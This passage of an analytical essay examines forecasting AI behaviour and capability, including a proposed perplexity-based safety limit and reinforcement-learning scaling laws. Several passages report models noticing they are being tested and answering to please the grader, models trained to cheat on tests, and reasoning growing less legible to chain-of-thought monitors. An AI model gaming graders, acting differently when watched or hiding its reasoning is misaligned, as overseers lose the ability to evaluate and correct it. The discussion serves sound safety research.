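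The paper uses the equation as an accounting method, and it can't fail as one because it holds for any set of rewards and responses. It becomes a risky prediction only with a further assumption, such as that flattering responses will keep earning 0.1 more reward than the others. That assumption could easily be wrong, since the other responses also change during training.

### Obstacles to a scaling law for behaviour

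Behaviour has no measure like loss, which everyone accepts and can compute from any text. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of an output, Held and colleagues the probability of agreeing with a statement, and Højmark and colleagues a difference between two altered copies of a model. Nobody has shown how to convert one of these measures into another. A model may agree that it would resist shutdown but never do so, and Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks, so a trend on coding tasks might not hold in conversation.

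Training after pretraining can also change behaviour a great deal with almost no extra compute. OpenAI trained models from the same starting point with the same amount of reinforcement learning, but in one version replaced a small fraction of the data with examples meant to teach beneficial traits. That version's behaviour improved well beyond the situations in the examples. A scaling law based only on compute would have predicted the same behaviour for both versions. Training models to behave badly also has large effects, which vary between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

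This resembles the problem with task scores, where the link between loss and ability holds best within one training recipe. Behaviour may be even harder to forecast, because developers change it whenever they dislike a test result. If a developer changes the training data after seeing a forecast that the next model will deceive users, that forecast is never tested.

Models may also act differently when they recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model notices the conflict between users and the grader, concludes that someone is testing it, and sides with the users because it expects that answer to score best. They chose these examples for illustration, not to measure how often this happens. Their method is meant to avoid the problem by training the belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt.

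This ability probably grows with scale, which is the main danger for an extrapolation. If only the more capable models recognize the test, the measured rates will be accurate for small models but too low for large ones, and the fitted trend will make future models look safer than they will be. Errors concentrated at one end of the range distorted the 2020 exponent in the same way. A model would have more trouble telling a test from deployment if the queries came from real use, which is another reason to follow the advice of Jones and colleagues on building test sets.

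Finally, some behaviour may be absent from every model that a developer can afford to study. In the example of flattery, if no response shows a trait, the trait has no covariance with reward, so training cannot select it and the equation predicts no change. If one response in a million showed a trait with the same advantage in reward, its share of responses would reach about 0.02% after 30 rounds, 0.9% after 50 and 50% after 76. Someone who read a few hundred responses at round 30 would probably not see it.

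### Whether better measures could help

In the same example, the trait's log-odds rise by 0.18 in every round, even while the trait is too rare to appear in a sample of that size. A developer who could measure very small probabilities would see a straight line from the beginning and could forecast when the trait would become common. Exact-match scores on arithmetic looked just as unpredictable until researchers examined the probabilities of individual tokens. Suitable measures may also exist for unwanted behaviour, and the elicitation probabilities of Jones and colleagues already provide one for a single model.

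Held and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. When they scored models on the letter of the answer to MMLU exam questions, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the same models on the letter together with the full text of the answer, compute explained 61%, while the highest accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%.

The comparison with task scores has limits. An exam question has one correct answer whose probability researchers can track across models, but a model can deceive someone in many ways, and a larger model may use ways that a smaller one never would. Repeated sampling can cover more of them, but it requires a very large number of answers and a reliable way to judge each one. Even with a better measure, forecasts could fail if developers change the training method or models recognize that they are being tested. Log-probabilities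 also made only some task scores predictable, and multiple-choice grades remained hard to forecast.

Researchers can test whether a measure is good enough by using it to make forecasts that might fail. Before a release, a developer could predict an interval for how many of the first hundred million queries will produce a particular kind of harmful answer, then compare it with monitoring results. For reward-seeking, a first attempt could use existing data, fitting the gaps at the first three stages of the o3 run to forecast the fourth. Three points determine little more than a straight line, and the fourth gap is already published, so a pre-registered forecast for a later stage of a new run would be a much stronger test.

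## Using perplexity to set limits on AI development

Researchers can forecast a model's loss much better than its behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to decide when to hold back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that they should compare their models' perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan as one in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

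Pachocki starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A token takes one bit to store if the model gives it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability is one eighth, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. In Pachocki's view, training such a compressor on a very large amount of data produces the intelligence, and most other techniques only harness it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, lists the advantages Pachocki sees in perplexity. It covers a broad range of abilities in one number and does not reach a maximum as exam scores do. It may also give warning of untested abilities, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

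### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The table gives some of these losses. The last column, from Kaplan's reply, shows each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
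|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.732 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which is like choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

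Setting a safety limit from these figures requires inferring loss from compute, capability from loss, and risk from capability, and the evidence gets weaker with each step.

### From compute to loss

A company bound by a limit would need to know before a training run whether the model would cross it, and scaling laws can predict this. Their forecasts for a fixed recipe are often accurate to within 1%, or about 0.007 on OpenAI's scale. That error is smaller than the 0.032 by which the unreleased model is still above the range where Pachocki expects the next advances.

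But OpenAI's series plots loss against date, so it is not itself a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. The models in the series do not all use the same training recipe, so their losses reflect better methods as well as more compute.

Better methods are also the main reason to limit loss rather than compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for regulating a model. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the forefront without exceeding that number in a single training run. A limit on loss would still apply to such a developer, because loss reflects improvements from any source.

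Extrapolating by date is much less reliable than extrapolating by compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take almost a year and a half at the earlier rate, but only about two and a half months at the later one.

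One explanation for the bend is specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, because its pace of improvement roughly doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year, and then to 0.225 by November, or about 0.04 a year, counting an unreleased model.

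The measurement may also distort the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. It also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures account for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The apparent lack of progress between the two models would then hide a real improvement.

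### From loss to capability

Across the whole series, capability rises as loss falls, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. There are large exceptions, though. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

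Loss doesn't fully determine the scores of Anthropic's models either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Most of this comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and the pretrained model's loss does not reflect what they learned. Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning does not reduce perplexity. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A safety limit depends on the most a model can do, because it is meant to ensure that a model within the limit cannot do certain things.

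Loss and measured capabilities have also improved at different rates. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has not accelerated by nearly as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have since hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use more output tokens, which perplexity does not capture.

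Even without reinforcement learning, a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a new model that is more confident than the old one will have worse perplexity unless its accuracy rises correspondingly. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Its loss is 0.69 nats, nearly all of it from the 10% it gets wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 is less accurate but has a lower loss, 0.50 nats.

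Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 describes the expected capabilities only vaguely. Almost any impressive result would confirm it, and even a disappointing model could count as transformative in some field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. To make the forecast risky in Meehl's sense, OpenAI would have to name tasks that its models fail at a loss of 0.732 and state the scores it expects on them at 0.70.

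### From capability to risk

The last inference, from capability to danger, has the least evidence behind it. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals of its own, but how dangerous it is also depends on its inclinations and on how well people can monitor it. No one has published a curve that relates loss to either factor.

Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning. A model with a low enough loss might therefore plan something harmful without writing down anything a monitor could read. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning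 on request. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

Anthropic's evidence on inclinations suggests the opposite. Kaplan published misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the most pretraining. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, a problem that also makes other forecasts of behaviour unreliable.

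Pachocki ties the limits to progress in monitoring and treats loss as a sign that a model may have abilities its developers haven't discovered. This is a more modest claim than that loss measures danger directly, and the mathematics results at 0.76 lend it some support. It justifies extra caution below a certain loss, but gives no reason to think that a model above that loss is safe.

### What a limit would encourage

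A limit based on pretraining loss would give companies a reason to raise the loss, which they normally try to lower, and Kaplan points out that they could do so with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. These changes need not harm the finished product, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, whereas a company could lower a model's score on a capability index only by making the product worse or lying about it. A measure that works well for research may stop working once it becomes a target, as with reward models.

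The loss is easy to inflate because it depends on every probability, including ones that never affect an answer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A milder trick would be enough. If a developer moved 5% of every token's probability to a meaningless symbol, the model's ranking of the real tokens would not change, but its loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, which is more than the difference between 0.732 and 0.70.

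A shared limit also requires a shared scale. Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different data in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. This problem looks easier to solve than the others. Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on nine collections of text and code, all more recent than the models' training data, and adjusted for their tokenizers. The main result was about the same for web text, code and other material. In any case, Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between one company's models matter most at first.

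Ivanov's main purpose was to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and all had gone through training in reasoning. Ivanov fitted the formula

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the constant c is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace would remain if the loss stopped falling. A year's progress would then take almost two years.

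The estimate assumes that companies would keep improving their later training at the same rate, but Ivanov doubts they would if later training were the only way left to make progress. Kaplan expects companies to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models, or even to move ordinary next-token prediction into later training, where the limit would not apply to it. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores at the expense of what its developers want.

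Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) likewise gives monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI at least as much weight as the usual performance measures.

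### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning had a reliable scaling law of its own, developers could forecast the gains that pretraining loss leaves out. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one. It predicts a model's average pass rate on a set of problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. Khatri and colleagues chose it over a power law because its fits were much more stable.

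They measured the pass rate every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training, and generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to include it. The formula helps developers distinguish two kinds of improvement. A new training method may raise the ceiling A, or it may only reach the same ceiling sooner. A method that is only faster can look better in a short run and mislead a developer about which method to scale up.

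A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that a simpler formula, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted results. In mathematics, extrapolations were very reliable up to twice the fitted compute, but they varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. According to the paper, the S-curve usually levels off only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford.

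A doubling is a weak test. Take an S-curve with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, B = 1, and C_mid at half the largest fitted compute. A straight line can follow it to within about 0.1 points over the last fourfold range of the fit:

| Compute, relative to the largest fitted value | S-curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1/2 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
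| 1 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 times | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 10 times | 58.1% | 68.8% |
| 100 times | 59.8% | 91.0% |

At twice the compute, the forecasts differ by 1.3 points, which noise could easily hide. At 100 times, the S-curve has leveled off below 60% and the straight line is above 90%. This larger gap is the one that matters for a limit on pretraining. If the S-curve is right, a company that could not lower its loss would soon get little more from reinforcement learning until it found a method with a higher ceiling. If the straight line is right over that range, the company could keep improving capability by adding compute, and the limit would achieve much less.

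The law also covers only problems like those in training. It forecasts a pass rate on mathematics or code, but a company's choice of reinforcement-learning tasks can change what a model is able or inclined to do in other areas. Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model matched a model with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Forcing companies to use smaller pretrained models might therefore make each later gain require more compute, which would help the limit work. To measure that effect, researchers could pretrain models to several losses, give each the same reinforcement learning, and publish a forecast of how A and C_mid will change at the next lower loss.
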